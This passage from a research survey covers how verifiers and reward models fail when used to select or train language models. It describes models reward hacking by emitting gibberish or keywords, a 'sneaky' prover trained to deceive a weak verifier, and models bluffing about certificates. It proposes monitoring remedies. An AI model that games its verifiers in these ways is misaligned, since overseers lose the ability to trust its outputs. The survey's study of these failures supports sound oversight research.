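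Accepted programs also became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, because models solved the easy problems early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted program is worth using only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. At this ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so a better verifier would allow more attempts.

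Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison with 17 models and appeared to find the opposite. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The results look opposite because Iyengar divides by the number of wrong programs, while the other paper divides by the number of accepted programs. Suppose Vicuna is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Out of 100 programs from each, the tests accept 10 right and about 1 wrong from Vicuna, and 90 right and about 3 wrong from GPT-4o. About 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

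If the verifier gives scores, setting a separate threshold for each labeler can reduce this effect. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold for each labeler so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the 70B model's wrong answers.

Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls barely changed final accuracy there compared with one call. On GPQA, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system chose among 64 answers.

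Sampling more answers can also bring large gains. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as it generated and checked more of its own answers, and it overtook OpenAI's o1-preview. But *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that using a verifier to steer partial solutions beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples and did worse when there were many. These results are compatible, because accuracy falls sooner when answers that fool the verifier are more common.

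### Overoptimization of reward models

Selection leaves the labeler unchanged. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so it can lead to tricks that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with GPT-3 models. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimized a language model against each of the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell:

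- picking the best of n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

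With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true reward from best-of-n sampling is highest at about 150 samples. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the maximum is 25% higher and comes at about 1,400 samples.

Larger reward models gave higher true rewards. In reinforcement learning, their size affected the true reward almost entirely through β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

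The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for weak verifiers, since the larger model didn't exploit the reward model more. But the comparison covered only two sizes of GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about current labelers.

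### Training against verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer work often uses reinforcement learning in which a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers a question several times, and each answer's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets +2.65. If it accepts four, each of those gets +1. A single false acceptance on a hard question therefore strongly influences training.

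*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. In another study of arithmetic tasks, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model could learn to write the word.

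*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that tricks working on many questions also spread more during training. Training a separate copy of the model for each question removed the effect. The initial share of tricks also matters. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose while correctness fell when that share was 0.5, but both rose when it was 0.1.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *From Accuracy to Robustness* how a verifier can look better on ordinary answers and be worse for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with known answers. A program compared each of the model's answers with the key, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the ones the program rejected. Training with both gave an average accuracy of 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone.

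They then fine-tuned the verifier, which improved both its precision and its recall on a fixed set of answers. But when they trained a model against it, the verifier's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish. Even the best version of the model from that run reached only 55.6%.

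The verifier that had not been fine-tuned was also easy to fool in direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to find the tricks that worked in those tests, so a stronger labeler might have found them. A discriminative verifier, which writes no reasoning, was much more robust, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. All these verifiers had access to the correct answer, which most label verifiers lack.

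*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and science questions to satisfy a list of criteria, with a verifier checking each response. To measure false credit, the researchers compared two verifiers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many of the newly credited criteria at each checkpoint were rejected by all three panel models.

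| Verifier used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of the medical criteria received credit from GPT-4o mini but not from the panel majority. That low rate would have been a poor predictor of the later results. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

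Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required content, or addressed the right topic without making the required claim. A better verifier can't fix a bad list of criteria. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who didn't see the criteria tended to prefer the original model's responses.

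Some fixes stop only one trick. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, reports that an agent fooled the judge by filling its output with increasingly complex code. Adding a style check stopped this.

### Training a strong model to convince a weak verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues made deception part of the training. They wanted a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker verifier could check, and hoped this would also make the solutions easier for people to check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover. The problems were grade-school math with known answers.

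In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from every earlier round. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigned it either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. In either role, its solutions had to score well with the verifier, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect.

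The reward depended on how far a solution's score was above the average for the same problem and role. A helpful solution 0.5 above average earned +0.5 if it was correct and −0.5 if it was incorrect, and a sneaky one earned the reverse. Any solution at or below the average got −1. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without judging the math.

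The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing errors. The verifiers also became harder to fool in separate attacks. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The main verifier, which was smaller, remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds. The verifiers also became better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were correct.

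The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. The verifier did not become harder to fool when the two had equal compute, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor training settings could also explain both failures.

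To test the effect on people, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors. People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, and they became faster over the rounds. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

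The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Some of that loss may be avoidable, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. This made solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy, but the researchers did not test it on people.

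*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that can earn a reward either by producing a certificate that a program checks or by just claiming that one exists. The reward for the claim doesn't depend on whether it is true. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. A labeler may therefore be most likely to bluff on the items where it is least able to justify its label.

### Keeping the score meaningful

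Retraining the verifier on the labeler's latest output is the most direct remedy. Kirchner and colleagues tested this in a simpler experiment, where they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round they waited until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to find a new exploit each time, but the verifier did not always become more resistant to other attacks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also alternates between improving a verifier and using it to train a model that writes proofs. It adds a check on the verifier's criticisms, which reduces how often the verifier reports errors that don't exist.

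Retraining a judge doesn't remove every weakness. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge on the tricks they had found. This reduced false acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found short strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

A second verifier, kept out of selection and training, can reveal when the first has stopped being reliable. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and Mahmoud and colleagues used the three-model panel. In both cases, the training score alone did not reveal the problem. The operator can stop training when the second verifier's score stops rising, but an operator who uses that score to choose between many versions of the labeler starts to optimize against the second verifier too.

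The second verifier can also share the first one's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned patterns that fooled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. An operator should therefore also have people check a random sample of the highest-scoring labels after selection or training. In the invented example with ten answers per question, about 10% of the selected answers are wrong, so checking 30 by hand would find at least one wrong answer 95% of the time. Submitting a blank answer, a single symbol and a page of gibberish to the verifier takes even less work and would have exposed the weakness that Huang and colleagues' model exploited.
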